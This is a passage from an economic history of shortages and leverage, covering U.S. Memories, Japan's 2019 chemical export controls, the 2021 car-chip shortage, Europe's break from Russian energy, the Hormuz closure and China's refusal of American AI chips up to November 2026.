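Kane accused big companies of having a short memory. But a purchase commitment costs money in the years when chips are plentiful, so a sensible buyer might refuse even if it remembered 1988 perfectly well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip from the joint plant costs a member $10, while the market price is $20 in a shortage year and $6 in any other. A member that must take a million chips a year saves $10 million in a shortage year and loses $4 million in each of the others. If *q* is the fraction of years with a shortage, joining pays when

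$$10q > 4(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \frac{4}{14} \approx 0.29$$

The Tech Monitor article listed earlier shortages in 1980 and 1984, which makes about one year in four, slightly too few for joining to pay. But if the plant would also save the member another $10 million of lost profit on computer sales in each shortage year, joining pays when *q* is above 0.17. So a company that had lost many sales in 1988 had a reason to join, and one with good long-term contracts, such as Sun, did not.

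Investors needed buyers who would stay through the years when chips were cheap, but buyers wanted to be free to shop around in those years. A buyer could also benefit without joining, since a new plant's output would lower the market price for everybody.

Events after 1990 suggest that the refusers judged correctly. Leaders of the chip industry predicted another severe shortage within two years. But in April 1992, Micron complained to the American government that South Korean firms were selling DRAM too cheaply. U.S. Memories would have been starting up around then, and its members would probably have paid more than the market price.

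Two founders found other sources of memory almost at once. On 22 January Intel agreed to sell chips made by NMB Semiconductor, a Japanese firm, and two days later IBM and the German company Siemens agreed to develop a 64-megabit chip together. Intel and IBM both said their deals did not depend on the failure of U.S. Memories.

The computer makers had more success acting together in Washington. In early 1989, IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard formed a lobbying group that other companies could join for $50,000 without promising to buy anything. The group opposed the price floors, and the United States and Japan left them out of their new agreement in 1991. The victory may have mattered little by then, because market prices had been well above the floors since 1988.

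### Whether chips gave Japan power over the superpowers

In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara and Sony's chairman, Akio Morita, published *The Japan That Can Say No*, a collection of speeches for Japanese readers. Ishihara argued that both superpowers were coming to depend on Japanese technology, and that Japan could use this to make them compromise. His best-known example was that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Morita wrote mainly about business, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found his tone much less shrill than Ishihara's. The Pentagon made an unauthorised translation that summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Samurai Behind the Bow* (1991).

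Others took the idea seriously before the book drew attention to it. Vogel (1989), in *Japanese High Technology, Politics, and Power*, quotes the commentator Hajime Karatsu, who believed that halting chip exports would turn the United States "upside down". The defence analyst Martin Libicki replied that such a threat could work only once, because the Americans would then quickly develop their own supply. Vogel thought Japan might avoid this by repeatedly offering its best technology and selectively withholding it. He also doubted that American substitutes would be ready in time or work as well.

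The year 1988 was a good test of whether the chip shortage gave Japan leverage over the United States, because American buyers were desperate. Japan wanted the United States to lift the remaining tariffs, on $165 million worth of goods, before a summit in June. American officials refused, and the tariffs stayed until 1991. To have them removed, Japan accepted the 20% market share, previously in a secret letter, in the text of the new agreement. The chip makers had earned a lot of money from the shortage, but their government does not seem to have gained any change in American policy.

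As far as the record shows, though, Japan never threatened to stop selling, although on Emerson's view power can exist without anyone using it. Such a threat would have been hard to believe, because Japan relied on the United States for its defence and its chip makers would have lost some of their best customers. Those makers were also private companies, and in 1986 MITI could not even get them all to respect a price floor.

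High prices also brought in the competitors who ended Japan's dominance. Samsung and Hyundai had been losing money on chips before the 1986 agreement. Higher memory prices made it easier for them and for Goldstar, a third Korean company, to enter the market. By about 1997 Samsung was the world's largest memory maker, and the three Korean firms supplied 35% of the market, according to Tech Monitor. Japanese companies have since almost disappeared from the memory business, and in the 2026 shortage nearly all DRAM came from South Korean, American and Chinese firms.

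Libicki was therefore right that the dependence would not last. But Japan lost its position without ever cutting off supplies, and most of the replacement chips came from South Korea rather than the United States. Japan kept a stronger position in chipmaking materials, and in 2019 it restricted their export to South Korea.

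## Chip shortages and energy cut-offs, 2019 to 2026

On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced stricter controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Until then, one bulk licence had covered many shipments. From 4 July exporters had to apply separately for each contract and name the end user, and the government could refuse. It cited "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of materials with military uses. News media suspected that the real motive was a dispute over forced labour during the Second World War. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Korean victims, and Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, later wrote that this dispute had led to the controls, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's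 Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*.

### Japanese chemicals and South Korean chip makers

Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, put Japan's 2018 sales to South Korea at only about $73 million for hydrogen fluoride and about $510 million for all three categories. Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports. Like gallium, the chemicals cost chip makers little but were indispensable.

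| Chemical | Use | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Estimated effect on Japan's exports to South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning wafers | 32% | Down 97% |
| Photoresist | Printing circuit patterns | 88% | Little change |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible displays | 21% | Little change |

Hydrogen fluoride shipments fell by 83.7% in volume between June and July 2019 (The Japan Times, 2019). Makioka and Zhang's 97% is the estimated fall in export value over the whole third quarter, relative to similar Japanese products and to sales to other countries. Exports of the other two chemicals hardly changed, partly because the controls covered so little of them. The restricted photoresist, used in the most advanced scanners, was less than 1% of its customs category by weight. In December the government also allowed three-year bulk licences for some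 photoresist.

The customs figures understate how much South Korea relied on Japanese hydrogen fluoride. China supplied 63% of the imports, but chip makers need a highly purified liquid form. Japanese firms held 80% to 90% of the world market for that form, according to Kwon's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Two companies, Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical, made most of it.

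South Korean buyers found other sources within months. Imports of hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan jumped. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose to about ten times what Makioka and Zhang would have expected without the controls, mainly because buyers switched to a much more expensive kind. Samsung was reportedly buying it from a joint venture part-owned by Japan's JSR, so some of the new supply was Japanese photoresist that the controls did not cover.

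South Korean production also grew. According to ETNews, Soulbrain doubled its capacity for high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began making the gas form. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, examined the accounts of listed South Korean companies. Those that could make the restricted materials added plant and sold more, but did not spend more on research. This suggests that the know-how already existed and that South Korean chip makers had little reason to use it while Japanese supplies were reliable.

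The controls may still have done some damage. Makioka and Zhang estimate that imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter of 2019, possibly because chip makers postponed deliveries until they were sure of their chemical supply. Trade in such expensive machines is uneven from quarter to quarter, so the figure may overstate the effect. Chip exports also fell late in the year, but the memory market was already in a slump.

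The Japanese suppliers were clearly worse off. Morita Chemical, which sent more than 90% of its exports to South Korea, could ship nothing there for six months, and its annual net profit fell by 90%. Stella Chemifa's operating profit fell by 88% in the third quarter of 2019. The Japanese government let Stella Chemifa resume exports in November, and Morita shipped again on 8 January 2020. Kwon attributes the approvals partly to these losses and partly to South Korea's progress in making its own supplies.

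South Korean customers only partly returned to Japanese suppliers. Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board* gives Japan's share of South Korean hydrogen fluoride imports as 42.9% in the year before the controls, 9.0% in the year after and 14.0% in the year after that. By 2023 it was a little over 20%. For photoresist, which was harder to replace, the share fell only from 93.2% in 2018 to 77.4% in 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*. Sources disagree about fluorinated polyimide.

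Japan lifted the controls on 23 March 2023, after a new South Korean government announced that a third party, instead of the Japanese companies, would compensate the victims. This was close to what Japan had wanted, but the concession probably owed more to a new president who wanted better relations with Japan than to the controls. The government that first faced the controls never gave way, and by the time of the concession South Korea needed Japanese hydrogen fluoride much less than it had in 2019.

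### Why car makers went to the back of the queue

Car makers are known for bargaining hard. Many demand a lower price from their suppliers every year and have parts delivered hours before they need them. Yet in 2021 they had to stop production lines because they could not get enough microcontrollers, cheap chips that operate parts such as brakes, airbags and windows.

When the pandemic cut car sales in 2020, the car industry ordered fewer chips. TSMC's revenue from car chips fell by 23% in the third quarter, to 2% of its total, while its revenue from smartphone chips rose by 12%, to 46%, according to TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020). The fall in car chips therefore cost TSMC about 0.6% of its quarterly revenue, while the growth in phone chips added about 5%. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but other customers had replaced the lost car orders several times over.

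Car sales then recovered faster than the industry had expected. In TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said car customers were still reducing orders in the third quarter and suddenly returned in the fourth. By then other customers had filled many of TSMC's production lines. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners (2021) forecast that the shortage would reduce world car production by 7.7 million vehicles that year and cost car makers $210 billion in revenue, about double its estimate in May. AlixPartners blamed pandemic lockdowns in Malaysia, among other things.

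That is about $27,000 of lost revenue for each missing car, and a microcontroller usually costs a few dollars. A car maker should have been willing to pay a hundred times the normal price for the last chip it needed. By the earlier section's bargaining arithmetic, a buyer that values chips so highly can always outbid the next in line. Car makers had trouble doing so for several reasons.

First, car makers usually had no contract with the foundry. A car maker bought a brake system from a parts company, which bought the microcontroller from a chip company such as Infineon or NXP, which might have TSMC make it. Car-chip companies typically outsourced about 15% of their production, mainly microcontrollers, and TSMC had 60% to 70% of those orders, according to an analyst quoted by Taiwan News. A car maker's offer to pay more had to pass through two or three other companies before it reached the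 foundry.

Paying more also couldn't get the chips made quickly. A wafer takes months to go through a foundry, and the car industry needed chips made with older processes, with circuits of 40 to 65 nanometres, in which foundries were investing little. TSMC planned to spend $25 billion to $28 billion on capacity in 2021, about 80% of it on its most advanced processes and only about 10% on speciality processes.

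The foundries had also promised their capacity to customers who had not cancelled. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, was running at full capacity and wanted to make more room for car chips, but its finance chief said its commitment to other customers "will not change", according to Engadget's *TSMC ramps up auto chip production as carmakers wrestle with shortages*. A foundry that sold a loyal customer's place to the highest bidder would earn more that year but might lose the customer in the next slump. Cachon and Lariviere's study of allocation by past sales describes the same incentive. Car makers, usually the suppliers under such a rule, were now the buyers, and they had just given up their place by cancelling orders.

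Apple, by contrast, brought in a quarter of TSMC's revenue in 2021, according to Statista. Even with other buyers waiting, TSMC would have struggled to replace a customer of that size at the same price. Peter Hanbury of the consultancy Bain told Nikkei Asia (*MacBook and iPad production delayed as supply crunch hits Apple*, 2021) that such large buyers could demand priority. He said they also planned production jointly with chip makers and knew where their parts came from, so they could see shortages coming.

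The contrast between Apple and car makers is a little misleading, because they mostly did not compete for the same machines. Apple's main processors came from TSMC's newest lines and microcontrollers from its older ones. Even with priority, Apple had to delay production of some MacBooks and iPads in April 2021. Hanbury explained that demand for some products had outgrown the total capacity available. A strong buyer can get chips ahead of others, but it can't get chips that nobody has the capacity to make.

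Toyota could wait longer for chips than other car makers because, after an earthquake interrupted its supplies in 2011, it had asked its suppliers to hold several months' stock of important chips. It kept most of its plants running into the summer of 2021, when its rivals were already closing theirs. Then it too ran short and cut its planned output for September by 40%.

### What governments and contracts changed

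In a January 2021 letter quoted by NDTV, the German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, asked his Taiwanese counterpart to stress to TSMC how important extra capacity was to the German car industry. The American and Japanese governments also asked Taiwan for help. Ehrhardt reports in *TSMC to Start Dedicating New Capacity to Auto Chips First* that a senior Taiwanese official pointed out that the car makers had dropped their own orders.

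TSMC had already called the car shortage its top priority. It offered car makers first claim on new capacity, and by the third quarter it was giving car chips and Apple's orders precedence over chips for PCs and servers, according to industry sources cited in Chao and Shen's *TSMC to give top priority to car chips, Apple orders*. Car chips rose from 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020 to about 4% in 2021.

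The appeals got the car industry higher priority without any government having to compel TSMC, though they may not have been the only reason. The industry accounted for 3% of TSMC's revenue and would hardly have got first claim on new capacity on commercial grounds alone, and Taiwan, which few countries recognise, had reason to please Germany and the United States. But car chips were also profitable again, and TSMC could give them new output without breaking a promise to anybody.

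The contracts that followed made cancelling more expensive. The American chip maker Microchip offered priority to customers who placed twelve months of orders that they could neither cancel nor postpone. General Motors went further in 2023 and reserved capacity for its suppliers' chips directly at the foundry GlobalFoundries. Many foundry customers also paid in advance, but SemiAnalysis reports that AMD and MediaTek, two of TSMC's preferred customers, got most of the advanced wafers they needed with almost no prepayment.

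Under these terms, buyers secured supply mostly by giving up the right to leave their contracts. When demand for many kinds of chip fell in 2023, some GlobalFoundries customers had to pay for capacity they no longer wanted. Car makers and chip companies that were planning further ahead helped add supply instead. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each took a 10% stake in a TSMC plant in Dresden, which the German government agreed to support with up to €5 billion.

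### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas and 30% of its primary energy, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether to stop buying its energy. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Chancellor Olaf Scholz warned that whole branches of industry would have to close and called it "irresponsible" to rely on economists' models, according to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023).

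The model he had in mind came from the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues, who published *What if?* on 7 March 2022. They estimated that an end to Russian energy imports would reduce German output by between 0.5% and 3%, so at worst by less than the pandemic had in 2020. The estimate depended mostly on how easily people could replace gas with other things. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Let *E* be the amount of gas available and *Y* the output of the economy, each as a fraction of its normal level, and let θ be the share of gas in costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can stand in for gas, and it is zero if they can't do so at all. Then

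$$Y = \left[\theta E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\theta)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Suppose gas makes up 1% of costs and the supply falls by 30%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

People who expected industry to collapse were in effect assuming that the elasticity was close to zero. The economists thought that even a little substitution would prevent most of the damage. They had a good argument, but the table also partly supports their critics, because the loss rises very quickly as the elasticity nears zero. Nobody had measured the elasticity for a cut this large.

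In April 2022 Russia stopped gas deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles. It then cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, blaming technical faults and sanctions. The flow stopped at the end of August, and explosions wrecked the pipeline in September. The European gas price peaked that August at more than ten times its usual level before 2021.

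Germany replaced part of the lost gas with more from Norway and the Netherlands and with liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is cooled so that it can travel by ship. It also used about 20% less gas. Moll and colleagues found that industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. The economy shrank slightly for one quarter, in the winter of 2022 to 2023, and then stagnated. Output fell sharply in the sectors that use the most energy, but industrial output as a whole declined only a little. At a Brookings conference, Hassan (2023) remarked in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that the shock may have been major for BASF but not for the whole economy.

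Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick helped write the forecast, so they were judging their own work. The outcome fits the forecast well, but it isn't a perfect test. The forecast was based on a sudden stop in the spring, whereas the cut came in stages over the summer, when demand is low and Germany could fill its stores. The following winter was mild. The government spent heavily on support, and Europe outbid poorer countries such as Pakistan for LNG cargoes. Expensive energy may also have contributed to Germany's stagnation since then.

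Hassan attributed much of the success to policy, since such models assume that prices still give people a reason to save. Germany's 2023 relief scheme mostly kept that reason. The state paid the difference between the market price and 12 cents a kilowatt-hour on 80% of a household's expected use, whatever it actually used. At a market price of 20 cents, a household expected to use 10,000 kilowatt-hours would receive 8 cents on 8,000 of them, or €640. If it then saved 1,000 kilowatt-hours, its bill would still fall by the full 20 cents on each, or €200. The 1970s price ceiling on American petrol had given drivers the opposite incentive.

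Russia presumably wanted the cut-off to weaken sanctions and support for Ukraine, but Germany and the European Union kept up both. Moll and colleagues conclude that Germany could even have refused the gas first. According to the Brookings summary of *The Power of Substitution*, they call the delay in imposing sanctions "a major missed opportunity" to stand up to Russia's president. If Russia had nowhere else to sell the gas, buyers who refused it in the spring of 2022 would have hurt Russia while prices and its earnings were at their highest.

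### Gas that could not move and oil that could

Russia could not easily sell the gas it had sold to Europe elsewhere, because that gas came from western Siberia through pipelines that ran only to Europe. The European Union had bought about 155 billion cubic metres from Russia in 2021, most of it by pipeline. Russia's one pipeline to China could carry at most 38 billion a year, about a quarter of that, and drew on other fields, in eastern Siberia. A second pipeline from the western fields would take years to build, and China had not yet agreed to a price. In 2023 the state gas company, Gazprom, made its first annual loss in more than two decades.

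The European buyers looked just as tied to the pipelines, but they could import LNG by ship from the United States or Qatar once they had somewhere to unload it. Germany opened its first floating terminal in December 2022, within a year of deciding to build one. So the buyers could replace Russian gas faster than Russia could find new buyers. Russia had built up the kind of dependence Hirschman described, but it turned out to depend on its buyers too.

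Oil was different because most of it travels by tanker. In December 2022 the European Union stopped buying Russian crude that arrived by sea. Russia sent it to India, China and Turkey instead, and its total oil exports hardly fell. India, which had bought almost no Russian oil before the war, was getting more than a third of its crude from Russia by 2023.

Russia did have to accept a lower price. In January 2023 its main export blend, Urals, sold for about $50 a barrel, while Brent, the world benchmark, was around $83. The voyage to India was much longer, and only a few large buyers were willing to take the oil, which gave them the kind of leverage that Iran's few customers had in 1951. A seller shut out of most of the market must give its remaining customers a discount, even when oil in general is not cheap.

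### The price cap on Russian oil

The G7 countries, the European Union and Australia added a price cap on the same day as the European embargo. They wanted Russia to earn less from its oil but to keep exporting it, because a large cut in supply would have raised the world price. Western companies could ship, insure or finance Russian crude for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less.

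Countries that had largely stopped buying Russian oil were therefore using the cap to try to dictate the price to those that still bought it. Their leverage came from controlling insurance and shipping that Russia needed, since Western firms insured most of the world's tankers and Greek owners carried much of Russia's oil. The cap is a good example of the control version of the claim, and its results show how long such control can last.

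Russia's income dropped sharply at first, with government oil and gas revenue 45% lower in the first quarter of 2023 than a year earlier. How much of this drop the cap caused is uncertain, because the embargo came into force at the same time, gas exports to Europe had collapsed and world oil prices had fallen. Urals was also already trading below $60 when the cap began, so many cargoes already complied.

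Russia and its trading partners then got around the cap by buying several hundred old tankers, often with obscure owners and insurers, which became known as the shadow fleet. The price of Urals rose above the $60 cap in the summer of 2023 and averaged about $83 in September, about $11 below Brent. Western services were still cheaper and safer, but Russia no longer needed them for most of its crude.

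The European Union later lowered its cap, to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026. The United States did not lower its own but sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies in October 2025. A lower cap takes more revenue from a seller that must obey it, but it also makes evasion more profitable. When Brent reached $95 in April 2026, a tanker carrying a million barrels could earn up to $51 million more by ignoring the cap, before any discount or extra shipping costs. Whether a lower cap reduces Russia's revenue depends mostly on how well governments police the fleet.

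### Europe's joint gas purchasing

In the summer of 2022, European countries raced to fill their gas storage before winter. A German company acting for the state spent close to €9 billion on gas at near-record prices. Each country's purchases raised the price for the others, so the case for buying together looked strong.

The European Commission opened a joint gas-buying platform, AggregateEU, in April 2023. Companies entered how much gas they wanted and when. The platform added up these requests, invited non-Russian suppliers to make offers, and matched the two sides. The companies then negotiated their own contracts. Governments had to ensure that companies in their country requested at least 15% of the gas needed to meet the storage targets, but no company had to buy.

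In the first round, companies asked for 11.6 billion cubic metres of gas and received offers for 13.4 billion, and the platform matched 10.9 billion. In 2023 as a whole it matched more than 42 billion. A match did not commit anyone to buy, however, and the Commission has never been able to show in full how many matches led to contracts or whether the buyers paid less than they would have on the ordinary market. Small companies and those in landlocked countries may have gained the most, because the platform introduced them to sellers they had not dealt with before.

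The timing makes it hard to call this buyers' leverage. By the first round, the European price had fallen to about a tenth of its peak, mainly because of the mild winter, lower consumption and extra LNG. In August 2022, when buyers most needed help, pooling their requests would have given sellers little reason to cut the price, since Asian importers were bidding for the same cargoes. The platform could not threaten to withhold the combined order because nobody had promised to buy together, so it resembled a marketplace more than a boycott or a cartel.

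### Ending Russian gas by law

Russia's share of the European Union's pipeline gas fell from 40% in 2021 to about 11% in 2024, and Norway became the largest supplier, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025). In January 2026 the Union adopted a law to end the remaining imports of Russian gas, despite opposition from Hungary and Slovakia, according to High North News' *EU Approves Russian Gas Ban In Decisive Break with Moscow*.

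The law bans new purchases of Russian gas and phases out existing contracts. For short-term contracts signed before 17 June 2025, the ban on LNG took effect on 25 April 2026 and the ban on pipeline gas on 17 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Phasing out Russian natural gas imports*. Long-term LNG contracts must end by 1 January 2027, and pipeline imports by 30 September 2027. Governments must penalise companies that break the rules. During the negotiations, the Commission also promised to propose a ban on the remaining imports of Russian oil, according to the European Parliament's *EU to phase out imports of Russian gas*.

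Writing the boycott into law discourages members from breaking ranks. It also weakens buyers' bargaining position, since a company that could return to Russian gas might use that possibility to get a better price from American or Norwegian sellers. European companies have given that up in return for protection against another cut-off, and the first deadlines arrived during a new shortage.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

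About 20 million barrels of oil a day, a fifth of the world's consumption, normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. A war between Iran and the United States and Israel cut that traffic drastically in March 2026. Oil rose above $100 a barrel, and diesel and jet fuel prices rose even more, according to Știrile ProTV's *Raport IEA*. The International Energy Agency called it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

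The Atlantic Council's *The Strait of Hormuz closure forces a choice* estimated in April that the crisis had removed 13% of the world's oil supply, compared with roughly 7% in 1973. Oil companies couldn't reduce the shortage by rerouting cargoes, as they had in 1973, because most of the oil could not leave the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could export some by other routes, but the rest was unavailable to all importers, including those who had no part in the war. On 13 April the United States began its own blockade, which stopped another 1.3 million barrels a day of Iranian exports.

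The importers' main defence was the stocks they had built up since the 1970s. On 11 March the agency's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, its largest release ever. That left more than 1.4 billion barrels in government and compulsory industry stocks, according to Infostart's *Kiderült, mennyivel csökken az országok vészhelyzeti olajtartaléka a történelmi döntés után* (2026). At the April rate of loss, 13 million barrels a day, the 400 million would cover about a month. Buyers must also refill the stocks later, and the Atlantic Council expected that replacing 650 million barrels over a year would add 1.8 million barrels a day to demand.

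Oil stocks could not cover the shortfall, so the agency also asked people to use less. It recommended working from home, lowering speed limits by at least 10 kilometres an hour and restricting cars in large cities, and it suggested reserving liquefied petroleum gas for cooking. The Atlantic Council warned governments against price caps and fuel subsidies because they weaken the effect of oil prices on how much people use.

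By July the feared crisis had still not arrived. The world had found ways to manage without the Gulf's crude, but experts doubted that this would last (Bittle, 2026, *Why the Iran war hasn’t caused a global oil crisis — yet*). That month, the agency's head warned that energy security would be at risk if the strait did not open within weeks (Gulf Times, 2026, *Global energy security at risk if Strait of Hormuz does not open*). The Hormuz crisis was still unresolved in mid-October, when the agency's members agreed to speed up the release of about 100 million barrels, including more than 20 million of diesel (Schuler, 2026, *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*). The 100 million barrels would replace about eight days of losses at April's rate.

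## China and American AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Europe outlawed Russian gas only after it had found other sellers. China turned down American AI chips while its own companies were struggling to get enough of them, so this is a harder test of what a boycott can achieve in a shortage. China also sells minerals that American factories can't easily replace, and it gained much more from those than from refusing the chips.

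### From the first controls to the H20

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of many machines for making them. Nvidia then designed slower versions for China that stayed under the limits. A year later BIS changed the limits to cover those versions. It also barred exports to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Nvidia responded with the H20, which was slower still but had fast memory that made it useful for running trained models.

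In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its stocks and supply orders for the chip, which few customers outside China wanted. The government began issuing licences in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 15% of the proceeds. By the end of that month, according to Fortune (2025), the government had not put the revenue share into a regulation, and the arrangement had produced nothing concrete.

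By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and in September the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the quarter to October if politics allowed. They came to about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, which also mentions growing competition from Chinese chips.

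### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20. BIS set the conditions in January, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. China and Macau together could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use. Each chip also had to pass through the United States for testing, where it incurred a 25% tariff.

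Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But deliveries were negligible in mid-July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, because the chips also needed China's permission to enter the country. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was deciding on imports case by case, and that most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

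In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. It isn't clear who owns them, but Nvidia or its distributors may still hold much of the stock. Even at $20,000 each the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the $2.4 billion of chips of that generation that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she gave no reason. According to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, she told CNBC that Nvidia no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, so the chip's age may have been part of the reason.

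### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not import chips could still rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not leading AI developers, but they became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, in part because data centres there served Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export, since the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

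On 16 November 2026 BIS published a rule against this practice, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works.

1. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo.

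2. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives this as about 750 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so two sites that each rent 500 H200s to Chinese companies would exceed the limit.

3. The rule follows the chip after its sale. A Malaysian data centre that starts with local customers and later switches to Chinese ones needs a licence for the switch.

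4. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see next. BIS claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited renting to Chinese companies. According to National Law Review, this claim will probably surprise many of the firms involved.

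Domestic politics affected the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier in a scandal that raised questions about whether China was using the company's chips illegally, according to CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang*. He returned on 23 November. In its press release, BIS (2026) said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

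### What the refusal cost Nvidia

The table compares Nvidia's total revenue, in billions of dollars, with its sales of licensed AI chips to China.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Licensed AI chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 46.7 | none |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | about 0.05 |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | close to none |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | close to none |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | close to none |
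| October 2026 | 115.8 | 2.4 |

Kress's $5 billion of H20 sales would have added 9% to Nvidia's revenue in the autumn quarter of 2025. Huang estimated the whole Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Without that market, Nvidia's revenue still grew by more than $12.5 billion in each of the last three quarters.

Nvidia had no spare supplies, so a chip it didn't make for China left room for one that an American cloud company wanted. The H200 and the newer Blackwell chips use closely related TSMC processes and the same scarce kind of memory. In November 2025 Nvidia described its cloud customers as sold out, and a year later Kress spoke of "demand far exceeding supply". BIS assumed the same trade-off in its condition about American customers. With spare supplies, Nvidia could have had both the Chinese sales and the growth elsewhere, so the growth alone doesn't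 prove that it replaced the lost sales.

The chips Nvidia had already made for China were harder to sell elsewhere, because the H20 was worth much less to other buyers. Nvidia sold some H20s outside China in the summer of 2025, but gained only $180 million, compared with the $4.5 billion charge it had taken on the chip. Most of the charge resulted from Washington's ban that April, before Beijing had refused any chips.

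Chinese demand also accounted for some of Nvidia's sales outside China. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If that is roughly right, Chinese companies were paying for far more Nvidia chips through foreign data centres than they bought directly. Beijing had kept most H200s out of the mainland while Chinese companies rented similar chips abroad.

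Kress replied that the rule would not reduce Nvidia's revenue because of the backlog of orders. She and Jefferies could both be right at different times, since Jefferies was counting the customers Nvidia would lose and Kress the ones waiting to replace them. Through October 2026 the evidence favours Kress, and Nvidia seems to have replaced any current sales it lost to Beijing's refusal. That could change as the queue shortens. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by the end of November analysts were citing chips on their way from Asia to American data centres as one reason for falling rental prices.

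Nvidia also risked Chinese programmers no longer writing software for its chips. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had argued in July 2025 for selling China enough chips to keep its developers addicted to American technology. A Chinese company that has spent two years moving its software to Huawei's chips may not switch back to Nvidia's when Nvidia has chips to spare.

### What China gained by refusing

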